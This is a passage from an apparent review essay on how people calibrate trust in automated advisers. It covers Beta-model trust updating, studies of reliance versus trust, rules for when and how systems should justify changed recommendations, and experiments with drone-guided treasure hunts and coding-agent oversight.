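In the Beta model, each new experience matters less as the record grows. At a = 4 and b = 2, one failure lowers the searcher's trust from 0.67 to 0.44. At a = 40 and b = 20 her trust is also 0.67, but the same failure lowers it only to 0.63. If the system is right with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

(r × success weight) / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

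With the weights above, that is 0.75 for an adviser that is right 90 percent of the time and 0.25 for one that is right half the time.

This stability suits a system that never changes. Suppose the searcher has followed 100 recommendations, 90 of them good, and her trust stands at 0.75. A sensor then ices over, and from now on only half the recommendations are good. After ten more, her trust has fallen only to 0.68. It takes 62 in all to bring it down to 0.50, and by then she has followed about 31 more bad routes.

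A real searcher might notice sooner, because five failures in ten would stand out after such a good run. The Beta model can't represent this because only the totals of successes and failures affect trust, so a failure this morning counts as much as one last month. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the robot's ability is constant, and call for tests with robots that learn and improve.

Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, looked for effects of order. Their 80 participants searched a hidden grid for odd circles alongside an automated searcher. The searcher then reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of those it had found, depending on its colour, a pattern participants had to discover themselves. This capability varied from trial to trial for one group and stayed the same for 21 trials at a time for the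 other.

Trust rose with capability in both groups, but current capability did not fully explain it. Adding information from earlier trials cut the typical error in predicting a group's average trust from 0.097 to 0.067 in the group with rapid changes, and from 0.062 to 0.048 in the other. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that people may give recent experience extra weight. However, everyone in a group saw the same sequence of trials, and the researchers think their models partly picked up cycles in that sequence. The model from the first group also predicted the second group's trust slightly worse than current capability alone did. The experiment supports the idea that earlier encounters affect later trust, but it does not show how quickly that effect fades.

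A model based on memory can let old experiences fade. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes one built with ACT-R, a general computer model of human thought in which recent and frequently used memories are easier to recall. The simulated operator decides whether to rely on an automated aid by recalling similar decisions. Its estimates of the aid's reliability closely matched people's ratings. For an adviser whose performance changes, this seems a more plausible starting point than a count in which nothing is forgotten.

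Even with better memory, the searcher may misjudge the drones. Guo and Yang assume that every task ends in a clear and immediately visible success or failure, but sound advice can still lead to an empty hole. If she counts every empty hole as a failure, and digs only at sites with a 20 percent chance of a target, her trust will settle at about 0.08, even though the drones' advice is as good as it could be. And when she ignores a route, she may never find out whether it would have led to a target. Once she distrusts the drones, she may therefore collect little evidence that could change her mind.

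Teammates could supply some of that evidence. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams. In this extension, a person also revises their trust in a robot after hearing how much a teammate trusts it. This would help the searcher only if her teammate's trust was well founded.

### When trust and behaviour diverge

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) tested whether a good model of trust also predicts what people do, as it would if trust determined reliance. Participants judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares, with the colours in a ratio of 51 to 49. They answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent for 40 participants and fell from 100 to 50 percent for another 40, in steps of ten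 percentage points.

Self-reported trust did not change significantly in either group, but behaviour followed reliability to some extent. When the aid contradicted participants' own answers, the share of cases in which they switched to its answer rose by about two percentage points per block of 50 trials as the aid improved, and fell by about three as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

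Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence on a system can change independently of trust. But the participants may not have learned anything about the aid. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a participant's first answer is right 70 percent of the time. When the aid disagrees, she switches 60 percent of the time if she was wrong and 40 percent if she was right, because she tends to feel less sure when she is wrong. If the aid is right half the time, she switches in 46 percent of disagreements, because she was right in most of them. If the aid is perfect, it disagrees only when she was wrong, so she switches in 60 percent. Her behaviour seems to follow the aid's reliability, although her opinion of the aid and her way of deciding have not changed.

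This would also explain how participants could respond to changes in an aid whose accuracy they could hardly judge. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants had too little feedback to tell how well they themselves were doing. Participants' final answers became more accurate as the aid improved, but that would happen even if they switched to its advice equally often throughout, because the advice was better.

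Trust can also fall as a system improves. Holland and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust fell over 300 trials whether the aid was getting better or worse. Performance still rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but the researchers did not measure dependence directly.

Professionals under pressure showed a different gap between trust and use. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators in a flight-like simulation with four simultaneous tasks. The aviators could hand any task to automation, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

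Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it. The type of task mattered much more. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavier workload, similar to searchers who follow advice they distrust when they are in a hurry.

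With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, perhaps because even 70 percent was good enough when they had three other tasks to do. Using the automation more improved their scores but did not lower their reported workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring it, which would mean they were relying on the automation and scrutinising it at the same time. The team recorded eye movements, which might help show whether the aviators did this, but did not include them in this analysis.

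Of the six studies reviewed by Fike and colleagues, only the one by Klingbeil and colleagues deliberately exposed participants to AI errors and measured how their reliance changed. None included a formal calibration analysis, which could check, for example, whether advice was right about 80 percent of the time when people put its chance of being correct at 80 percent. Ordinary trust ratings cannot replace this analysis. If someone gives a rating of 0.75 to a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, they might be underestimating it or just using the scale cautiously.

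In the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, reliance fell less than trust after errors, but in Holland's experiment, reliance shifted while trust stayed flat. Designers therefore can't correct for the gap between trust and reliance by assuming that reliance always lags behind trust. Finding out whether people have adjusted to a change in the system requires measuring their behaviour.

### When the advice itself changes

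All these studies changed how often a system was right. The drones in the treasure hunt also change which route they recommend, sometimes before the searcher can test the previous one. A changed recommendation is neither a success nor a failure in the Beta model, so it should not affect her trust.

*Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* (Tabrez, 2024) describes an augmented-reality search game by Tabrez and colleagues, a version of Minesweeper for a person and a robot. Players saw recommended actions, information about the likely positions of targets, or both. Seeing both improved performance and trust. But sudden changes of path frustrated players, who thought the changes made the system look unconfident. Some players over-trusted the system and others under-trusted it. Besides explanations, players wanted a way to judge the quality of the recommendations, and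 these requests led to the later work on justification by Luebbers and colleagues.

Tabrez does not report how many players trusted the system too much or too little, and frustration with a change does not prove that the change caused either error. The frustration is understandable, though, because a player who sees only a line on a display cannot tell whether the system is responding to good new evidence or switching between bad guesses.

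The example of the eastern and western sites shows how misleading this can be. Before the drone's pass, there was a 62 percent chance that the detector would stay silent over the eastern site, and silence was enough to reverse the route. So if the pass was already planned, the searcher could have known before heading east that a reversal was more likely than not, even with every part of the system working properly.

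The players were partly right, because the two sites had similar odds to begin with, so the system had only weak grounds for its first recommendation and easily reversed it. But they may have been wrong to treat weak grounds for a particular route as a sign of a poor adviser. An adviser that never reversed its routes in these conditions would look more confident but find fewer targets.

Changing behaviour also worried users of earlier adaptive software. *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) reports a study of test users of CALO, a software assistant that learned as people used it. The study identified eight themes that affected users' trust and concluded that explanations could address most of the concerns. This is evidence of what users wanted, but it does not establish that explanations would have made their trust more accurate, since an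 explanation can reassure someone about a system that deserves less trust.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Laboratory studies rarely last more than an hour or two, so they reveal little about what people do after months with a system. Anthropic, an AI company, has studied this with usage data from Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Claude Code carries out the work itself, so it is not strictly an adviser, but its users face a similar choice between checking each step and letting it work on its own.

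By default, users must approve each action an AI agent takes. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users turn on automatic approval for everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by the Greek Courier, reports that new users interrupt 5 percent of turns and experienced users about 9 percent, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic describes this as a shift in users' oversight strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something seems to need it.

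Reports of the study disagree about how much the interruptions matter. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* emphasises that experienced users interrupt more often, while The Decoder concludes that they don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since an increase from 5 to 9 percent of turns nearly doubles the rate but still leaves about 91 percent uninterrupted.

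The increase in interruptions could have causes other than experienced users paying closer attention. Someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting becomes her main way of stopping it, so she might do it more often even while watching less. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The comparison with new users also doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because experienced users are those who chose to keep using the product, and the product improved over time.

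The rise in automatic approval also doesn't prove that scrutiny has fallen by the same amount. Some of the rise may come from users learning to change a default setting they never liked, and their earlier manual approvals may not have involved much scrutiny. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people faced with repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. A user who approves prompts without reading them loses little protection by turning the prompts off.

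So the form of oversight clearly changes with experience, but the amount of scrutiny may have risen or fallen. Someone who reads a command before it runs can stop it from deleting a file, but interrupting afterwards can only prevent further deletions. Under the checking rule, a check is worth less if it comes after some of the damage is done, even if it finds the error just as reliably. Occasional interruption is therefore better suited to work that is easy to undo.

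Users also depend on the agent to decide when to consult them. Digital Watch reports that the agent pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. These pauses can alert a user to a difficult decision she would otherwise have missed. They help less when the agent is confidently wrong, because it then has no reason to ask.

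## When to give a justification

An adviser that stops to give a reason interrupts its user, so designers have to weigh what a justification adds against the attention it takes. Luebbers and colleagues reject the two simplest policies, never justifying and always justifying, and propose a formula for deciding when to give a justification.

### Silence and constant explanation

If the system gives no justification, an expectation mismatch remains unresolved. Each later drone pass changes the system's map but not the searcher's understanding of the search, so the two can diverge further.

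Luebbers and colleagues add that trust and reliance deteriorate when a system cannot justify its recommendations at such moments. They cite work by Correia and colleagues on robots that justify their own faults, which is a different situation because a reversed route may not involve a fault.

Constant justification has its own drawbacks, because every message interrupts the searcher and takes time to read. She may also habituate, responding less as the messages repeat. If nineteen messages in a row contain nothing she needs, she may dismiss the twentieth unread, even though it explains a reversal.

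The evidence that Luebbers and colleagues cite on frustration and habituation comes from neighbouring fields. Their source on frustration concerns robots that learn by asking people questions, and answering a question is usually more work than reading a reason. Their sources on habituation cover the brain's response to repetition, players' arousal during video games, and computer messages that interrupt people. People probably become habituated to explanations in a similar way, and the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic describes among users of its coding agent closely parallels this. But none of this evidence shows how many justifications a searcher can receive before she stops reading them.

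### The timing rule

The formula draws on value-of-information theory, which measures a piece of information by how much it is expected to improve a decision. Robots more often use the theory to decide whether asking a person a question is worth that person's time. The system built by Luebbers and colleagues instead uses it to decide whether a person would gain enough from being told something.

The system first estimates the person's plan. Because it cannot observe the plan directly, it assumes that she still intends to follow the last advice she received and still expects the reward that went with it. This assumption has some basis in the treasure hunt, because players learn where treasure is likely to be only from the drones.

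The system then calculates D, the difference in expected reward:

D = |reward the system expects from its new plan − reward the person expects from her own plan|

It also calculates T, the difference in path. For this it finds every square that lies on one of the two routes but not on both, and adds up a weight for each:

T = sum of δ^(distance from the person to the square)

The discount δ is a number between 0 and 1, so nearby squares count for more. Luebbers and colleagues chose this weighting because earlier research suggested that people care more about actions close to them. (Their paper writes γ for this discount and also for one of the weights in the next formula, though the two are unrelated.)

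The value of a justification is the largest of three quantities:

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

The designer sets the four weights by hand, along with a cost C, which depends on the task and on how the message reaches the person. The system gives a justification only if V is greater than C.

Suppose the formula is V = max(D, 0.5T, 0.6D + 0.3T), with a discount of 0.8 and a cost of 0.7. The difference in reward is 0.4, and three squares lie on only one of the routes. All these numbers are invented.

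| Distances to the three squares | T | 0.5T | 0.6D + 0.3T | V | Justify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | Yes |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | No |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 | No |

The combined term matters when both differences are moderate. With D at 0.6 and T at 1.2, neither D nor 0.5T exceeds 0.6, but the weighted sum is 0.72, which is just enough to trigger a justification.

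A searcher who is six squares from the first difference gets no justification at first, and the paper leaves unclear whether she gets one later. If the system keeps comparing the new route with her old one, V rises as she walks, and the justification appears when the first differing square is two squares away. But if the system assumes that she adopts each new route as soon as it appears on her display, the mismatch disappears from its calculations after one turn and she never gets a justification. Luebbers and colleagues take her plan from the last recommendation she received, which suggests the second reading, but they also describe the two mental models as diverging in the interval between justifications, which suggests the first.

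The same detail affects gradual changes, because a route that shifts by one square each turn may never differ much from the previous turn's route, yet after ten turns it can lead to a different part of the maze.

### Surprise and usefulness

The formula borrows from value-of-information theory, but V measures how surprising a recommendation should be, not how much a justification would improve the decision.

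Suppose the searcher is heading for an eastern site with a 31 percent chance of a target, while a western site has a 30 percent chance. A detector then registers nothing, which lowers the eastern figure to about 10 percent. Turning west would now triple her chance of finding a target, but D is only 0.01 because she originally expected 31 percent and the new plan offers 30. Whether the system gives a justification then depends entirely on T, and if the routes differ only at a distance, it gives none.

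The system can also give a justification when none is needed. If every site turns out to be worse than the system thought, D can be large even though the best route is unchanged, and the searcher would receive a justification for advice she was already following. A harmless detour to the same target can also make T large. With the weights above, three differing squares right in front of her would trigger a justification even if D were zero and the new path had little or no advantage.

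A stricter calculation would account for how much a justification changes what people do. Suppose half of searchers follow an unexplained reversal, 60 percent follow an explained one, and following it raises the chance of a find by 10 percentage points. Each justification then adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 finds on average, which the designer could compare with the time people spend reading. But the designer would need to know in advance how persuasive the justification will be. Surprise is easier to compute, and it is a reasonable substitute in the treasure hunt, where players without justifications followed the drones much less often on turns with a large mismatch.

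Luebbers and colleagues cite habituation as a reason to justify sparingly, but they describe the cost term C as a quantity to tune for each task and do not say that it rises after each message. If C is fixed, a run of large changes would produce a run of justifications, which is when habituation should be worst. A designer could instead raise C by 0.2 after every justification and let it fall back slowly. If surprises with a value of 0.98 came on three consecutive turns, and C started at 0.7 with no time to fall, the first two would get justifications (C = 0.7 and 0.9) but the third would not (C = 1.1).

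### A test with ten experts

To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed videos of three treasure hunts, each 21 turns long, to ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The videos paused at moments when the system could offer a justification, and the students rated how useful one would be at that point, from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| Timing | Justifications | Mean usefulness | Standard deviation |
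|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 | 1.47 |
| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 | 1.31 |
| Timing rule | 5 | 4.16 | 0.74 |

The comparison between the rule and the fixed interval is the most informative because both produced five justifications. The difference of 1.42 points therefore reflects the timing of the justifications, not their number. This supports the idea that a mismatch is a good time to give a justification.

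The score for justifying every turn could be low just because most turns were uneventful. If five of those 21 justifications came at moments as good as the ones the rule chose, and earned the same 4.16, the other 16 would need to average about 1.8 to give the overall mean of 2.34. So the low score does not show habituation, in which frequent messages make the well-timed ones less useful.

The students were also watching someone else play the game. Reading a message could not make them lose treasure or interrupt a task, so their ratings are probably weak evidence of how much a justification would hinder a player. As researchers in the field, they may have shared the designers' view that surprises should be explained. A person can also find a message useful without making a better decision because of it.

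Luebbers and colleagues tuned the weights for this one game and never checked the assumed mental model against what players were thinking. Their later experiment with 91 players used the rule in every group that received justifications, so it could compare different reasons but not different timings. Luebbers's doctoral thesis, *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), presents the same rule and the same ten-person test.

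### Explaining deviations or waiting for questions

An experiment that did measure behaviour found much less difference between policies. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021), 60 participants searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Each participant watched a robot's video feed and marked victims and structural changes on a paper map. A trained researcher behind a wall steered the robot and answered for it from a script. In each of two 20-minute missions, the robot had to leave its planned route at four blockages and four unexpected openings.

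The robot explained each deviation without being asked for one group, and only on request for another. A "pull prime" group also got explanations only on request, but began with a training session in which the participant had to start the conversation. The researchers hoped this would encourage questions. For the last group, the robot reported its progress but refused to explain anything.

Chiou and colleagues called the first policy "always explain", but it is closer to the timing rule than to giving a justification every turn. The robot gave reasons when it departed from a plan that the participant had on paper, which is when a mismatch was likely. The experiment is therefore better suited to testing whether explaining surprises is better than silence, and it cannot show what happens when a robot explains everything.

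The results on that question were inconclusive. The policy had no significant overall effect on how many victims participants marked correctly, how accurately they recorded changes to the building, how heavy they found the workload or how much they trusted the robot. Participants who always got explanations recorded changes more accurately than the pull-prime group, but not more accurately than those who never got them. The researchers compared every pair of groups without a strict correction for multiple tests, so this single difference could be due to chance.

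Chiou and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a "moderate level" of explanations was best. They based this on a regression across all the missions, regardless of group. They counted an explanation only when the robot answered a "why" question, and put reasons it volunteered in a different category. "Moderate" therefore describes how often participants asked why and got an answer. If the regression used raw counts, its fitted curves for victims found and map accuracy both peak at about one answered question per mission.

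The regression does not show that answering one question improves performance, because participants who never ask may not be paying attention and those who ask repeatedly may already be lost. The results for information that the robot volunteered are also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. A moderate amount was associated with the most accurate maps, but the coefficients for finding victims describe a curve that bends upwards, with no peak in the middle.

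The video feed may explain why reasons made so little difference. Chiou and colleagues point out that participants could often see the blockage as the robot turned away. The drone searcher cannot see a detector reading, so an explanation could tell her much more. This is consistent with giving reasons when there is a mismatch, provided that the system accounts for what the person can already observe. A system that responded only to the robot leaving its route would give unnecessary explanations, such as describing rubble the person can already see.

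The practical problem with waiting for questions is that people may not ask them, and most participants in the pilot study never asked the robot for information. The researchers therefore created the pull-prime group, but its training led people to ask more about the robot's location and progress, not more about its reasons. Chiou and colleagues suggest that asking is more work. A person has to realise what information is missing, form a question, send it, watch for the reply and process it, while someone who receives an unprompted explanation only has to notice and process it.

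An adviser that gives reasons only on request will therefore often give none when one would help, especially when the person is busy. A searcher who does not know about the drone's last pass may not realise there is anything to ask. But a request is better evidence of a mismatch than any estimate of her plan, so a system that volunteers some reasons should still answer questions.

### How early a reason must arrive

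The treasure hunt does not advance until each player moves, so a justification cannot arrive too late to read. A driver or a searcher on the move has less time. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues studied this with a model of attention based on how noticeable something is, how much effort it takes to look at, how likely it is to appear, and how valuable it is. In earlier work, they had used the model to predict that people need about three seconds to act on an explanation.

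Seventeen participants first responded to simple colour-word cues, which gave a baseline reaction time. They then played a game in which they had to collect coins of the colour named in a brief cue, amid distractions. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the cue, close to the prediction.

That figure is best treated as a minimum, because a sentence that compares two routes takes longer to read and weigh than an instruction such as "Collect the red coins". Many responses were also slower than the average. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 36 metres in 2.58 seconds, so an explanation that a navigation app gives 36 metres before a turn would come too late for many drivers, even if it were only a word or two.

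Bairy and colleagues wanted to learn how the best timing depends on workload. Their abstract reports that players rated the mental demand as moderate in a questionnaire, and that higher demand was associated with more effort and frustration. It does not describe any comparison between busy and less busy players, or between earlier and later cues. The experiment can be used to estimate how quickly people respond, but a fast response does not establish that three seconds is the best lead time.

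This is a problem for the timing rule outside a turn-based game. Because T gives more weight to nearby squares, the rule tends to trigger a justification late, just before the routes part. In the worked example, it does so two squares before the first difference. If the searcher crosses one square per second, she has two seconds to read the reason and change direction. A designer could fix this by measuring distance in seconds and always giving the reason early enough for people to use it.

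### Adjusting reasons to trust

Besides mismatch, unusually low or high trust could also trigger a justification. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested an assistant that gives reasons in these cases. Laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, 30 problems each. On every problem, participants gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and could change their own. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

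The doctors' trust in the assistant predicted which kind of mistake they made. When they disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the assistant, they switched to it 26 percent of the time if their trust was high and 8 percent if it was lower. When they disagreed with a correct diagnosis, they kept their own wrong answer 68 percent of the time if their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the assistant give reasons for its answer when the last trust rating was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when it was above 8. Most of their experiments used a simulated assistant, but in one, laypeople worked with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. Each group had 30 participants, and the reliance figures are for cases where participants had first disagreed with the model.

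| Trust before the question | Outcome | No added reasons | Reasons adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Rejected a right answer from the model | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Accepted a wrong answer from the model | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Final answer correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

With the simulated assistant, Srinivasan and Thomason also tried showing reasons on every problem. This worked less well than showing them selectively, and always showing supporting reasons made the doctors' decisions less accurate than showing no reasons. This result is stronger evidence against constant explanation than the expert ratings, because it measures what people decided.

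But habituation may not be the cause. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw supporting reasons every time also saw many misleading ones, and so stopped trusting the reasons. The well-calibrated version of the assistant was wrong 29 percent of the time, and it gave plausible arguments for its wrong answers too. For the opposing reasons, they suggest something closer to habituation, that people may have examined these less closely when they appeared on every problem. The experiments did not separate the two explanations.

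Part of the benefit may also have come from slowing people down, because participants who received supporting reasons could not give a final answer for 15 seconds. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause after the assistant's answer, with no reasons given, reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. When trust was low, showing people a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. For a searcher who trusts the drones too much, a short delay before she can accept a new route might therefore provide some of the benefit of a justification, if she has time.

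High trust can be warranted, however. If the drones are far better than the searcher at finding targets, a trust rating of 9 may be well calibrated, and giving her reasons against their advice could make her decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the assistant's ability. Luebbers proposes adjusting messages to the robot's confidence, encouraging people to accept its guidance when confidence is high and to think harder when it is low. Trust and confidence could complement each other as cues, since opposing reasons are most useful when a person trusts the system but the system's confidence is low.

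The assistant in these experiments could adapt to each person's trust only because participants reported it after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of answers and outcomes, but the estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings, between 0.25 and 0.51. On a scale where 1 means finding every moment of low or high trust with no false alarms, no method scored above 0.5. An adviser that relied on such estimates would often give supporting reasons to someone who already trusted it too much.

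However, the procedure suggests a way to avoid guessing the person's plan. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the assistant's, so any disagreement was visible. Players of the treasure hunt could mark their next dig site before seeing a new route, and the game could use that site instead of the last advice to calculate D and T. Doing this every turn would be tiresome, but occasional checks would show how often the assumed plan was wrong.

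## What the justification says and how people respond

The timing rule determines when the drones should give the searcher a reason, but not which reason to give. They could tell her that the new route will find more targets or show her the map that changed their assessment of the old one, and people respond quite differently to these two kinds of reason.

### Three explanations from an expert system

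Designers of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning with a set of rules, faced this choice decades ago. Ye and Johnson (1995) compared three kinds of explanation in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. A trace lists the steps that led the program to its conclusion. A justification gives the general knowledge that makes a step reasonable. A strategy explanation describes the program's overall plan for solving the problem.

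A trace for the searcher's reversed route might read: "No signal in the east. Estimate there down to 10 percent. West at 20 percent. Go west." A justification in this sense might be that a detector that fires over four out of five targets is rarely silent over a real one. A strategy explanation might be that the system first updates its estimate for every square and then plans a route through the best ones.

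Ye and Johnson had twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated auditing system. Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the same result in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. People are also least able to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one in those fields, and we cannot tell from the auditors' change in attitude which kind they were given.

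*A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) sorts the results of many such experiments by the purposes the explanations served. Under persuasiveness, it lists a second auditing experiment, which Ye published alone in 1995 and in which justification again did better than trace and strategy. But in a 2012 experiment by Tan, Tan and Teo, with a decision aid for shoppers, trace did better than the other two on usefulness and effectiveness. Effectiveness here means roughly that an explanation helps people judge an option without overrating or underrating it.

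The two results don't contradict each other, because shoppers and auditors differ in too many ways. But the results suggest that the most persuasive explanation may not be the one that best helps people decide. Nunes and Jannach recorded each study's conclusions as its researchers stated them, without questioning their validity, so the entries in their tables are only as reliable as the original experiments.

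### Four justifications for one change of route

Luebbers and colleagues use "justification" differently from Ye and Johnson. They distinguish policy-based justifications, which describe expected results, from environment-based ones, which present evidence. They also distinguish local justifications, which cover only the next goal, from global ones, which cover the whole task. All four combinations compare the new advice with the old, because a person who asks why she should go west usually means "why west rather than east?"

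The table shows how each might present the reversal in the running example, where the chance of a target in the east has dropped from 30 to 10 percent and the chance in the west is still 20 percent. The wording and numbers are invented but follow the forms the researchers used.

| Type | What the searcher sees |
|---|---|
| Policy-based, global | "The new route should find 3.1 targets overall, the old one 2.6." |
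| Policy-based, local | "The new route should take 20 moves to find a target, the old one 40." |
| Environment-based, global | A heatmap of the whole area that alternates between the old odds and the new ones, with figures at the two sites: east 30 then 10 percent, west 20 percent both times |
| Environment-based, local | The same alternating figures at the two sites, with the rest of the map blank |

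The figures of 20 and 40 moves hold if every attempt takes four moves, including the dig, and later sites offer the same odds. A 20 percent chance then gives an average of 4 / 0.2 = 20 moves per find, and a 10 percent chance gives 4 / 0.1 = 40. The global forecast is harder to calculate. In the treasure hunt, the system estimated it with a rule of thumb that combined the odds along the route with the remaining uncertainty in the map, so a figure like 3.1 looks more precise than it is.

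With an environment-based justification, the player has to do some of the arithmetic that a policy-based one includes, and this can make good advice look bad. Suppose the old route leads to a site with a 30 percent chance of a target, 12 moves away, and the new one to a site with a 20 percent chance, 5 moves away. On the map, the new route appears worse. A local policy-based justification would compare 5 / 0.2 = 25 moves for the new route with 12 / 0.3 = 40 for the old one, showing that the new route is clearly better.

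On the other hand, the player can use the heatmap to check the advice, which she can't do with the sentence. If the map shows good odds for a square she has just seen under water, she has information that the drones lack.

The two types of justification also differed in format, with the policy-based ones written as sentences and the environment-based ones shown as flickering pictures. Some of the differences in how people responded may therefore come from reading a line of text instead of watching a map.

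### The experiment with 91 players

Luebbers and colleagues recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped 13 who found no treasure or repeatedly stopped playing, leaving 91 in five groups of 17 to 19. Four groups each received one type of justification, and the fifth received none.

Everyone played two rounds in a maze of 18 by 27 squares with 25 buried treasures. A round lasted 60 turns, and on each turn the player could move one square or dig. The drones covered several squares per turn, and their recommended route appeared as a green line ending in an orange cross. When the timing rule triggered a justification, the old route also appeared in grey.

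The researchers had expected the main difference to be between policy-based and environment-based justifications, so they also pooled the local and global versions of each. The table gives the pooled averages. "Mismatch turns" are turns when the timing rule called for a justification, whether or not the player's group received one.

| Measure | Policy-based | Environment-based | None |
|---|---|---|---|
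| Moves that matched the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| The same, on mismatch turns | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| The same, on mismatch turns | 1.70 | 2.93 | 1.85 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Interpretability of justifications (1 to 7) | 4.28 | 5.20 | – |

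Players given policy-based justifications followed the advice more often, found more treasure and moved faster than either other group. All of these differences were statistically significant. Environment-based justifications did not significantly improve compliance or the number of treasures found compared with no justification. On mismatch turns, the policy-based group complied significantly more than the environment-based group, but not significantly more than the no-justification group. The environment-based group took about a second longer on those turns than the other two groups.

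People found the extra treasure mostly because they followed the drones' advice more often. The drones gave good advice throughout, and the correlation between following it and finding treasure was 0.77.

Luebbers and colleagues also report that global justifications generally did better than local ones of the same type on the measures where that type was strong. Players complied 84.7 percent of the time with global policy-based justifications and 81.5 percent with local ones. But none of the follow-up tests found a significant difference between the global and local versions of the same type, and groups of 17 to 19 are too small to reveal modest differences.

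The grey line complicates the comparison with the control group, which presumably never saw it. A player who sees both routes will clearly see that the advice has changed. But the environment-based groups also saw the line and did not comply significantly more than the control group, so it is unlikely to explain why the policy-based justifications succeeded.

Most of that success came on turns when no justification was shown. In the videos that the ten experts watched, the timing rule triggered a justification on 5 of 21 turns. If the share was similar in the full game, compliance on the remaining turns was about 92 percent with policy-based justifications, 82 percent with environment-based ones and 77 percent with none. Policy-based justifications would then have a lead of about 14 points over none on these turns, twice the 7 points on mismatch turns.

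One persuasive sentence may therefore have produced many matching moves, because a player who has turned west usually keeps walking west. The players may also have fallen into the habit of following the line, which is consistent with their speed. Over the whole game, they were half a second per move faster than the control group, even though they sometimes had an extra sentence to read.

### More compliance, less trust

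Luebbers and colleagues found that players followed drones most when the drones gave policy-based justifications, but trusted those drones least. They analyzed trust ratings from 80 players after removing 11 for failed attention checks or inconsistent answers. Average trust was about one point lower with policy-based justifications than with environment-based ones, a significant difference. It was also lower than with no justification, but not significantly.

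No type of justification earned significantly more trust than giving none. On a seven-point scale, trust in the environment-based groups was only 0.16 points higher than in the control group. The researchers had predicted that environment-based justifications would earn more trust than both alternatives, so they describe the hypothesis as only partly supported. With so few players, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Even the difference between the two types is somewhat fragile, since trust did not vary significantly when the five groups were analysed separately (p = 0.064). Still, the experiment is not evidence that giving reasons makes people trust an adviser more.

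One possible reason people follow an adviser more but trust it less is that policy-based justifications sound like promises. If a player hears that the new route should take 20 moves to find a target, and those moves allow five attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, she will still find nothing about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). When that happens, the forecast looks wrong to her even though it was right. A map showing the 20 percent chance would at least let her see that each attempt is likely to fail.

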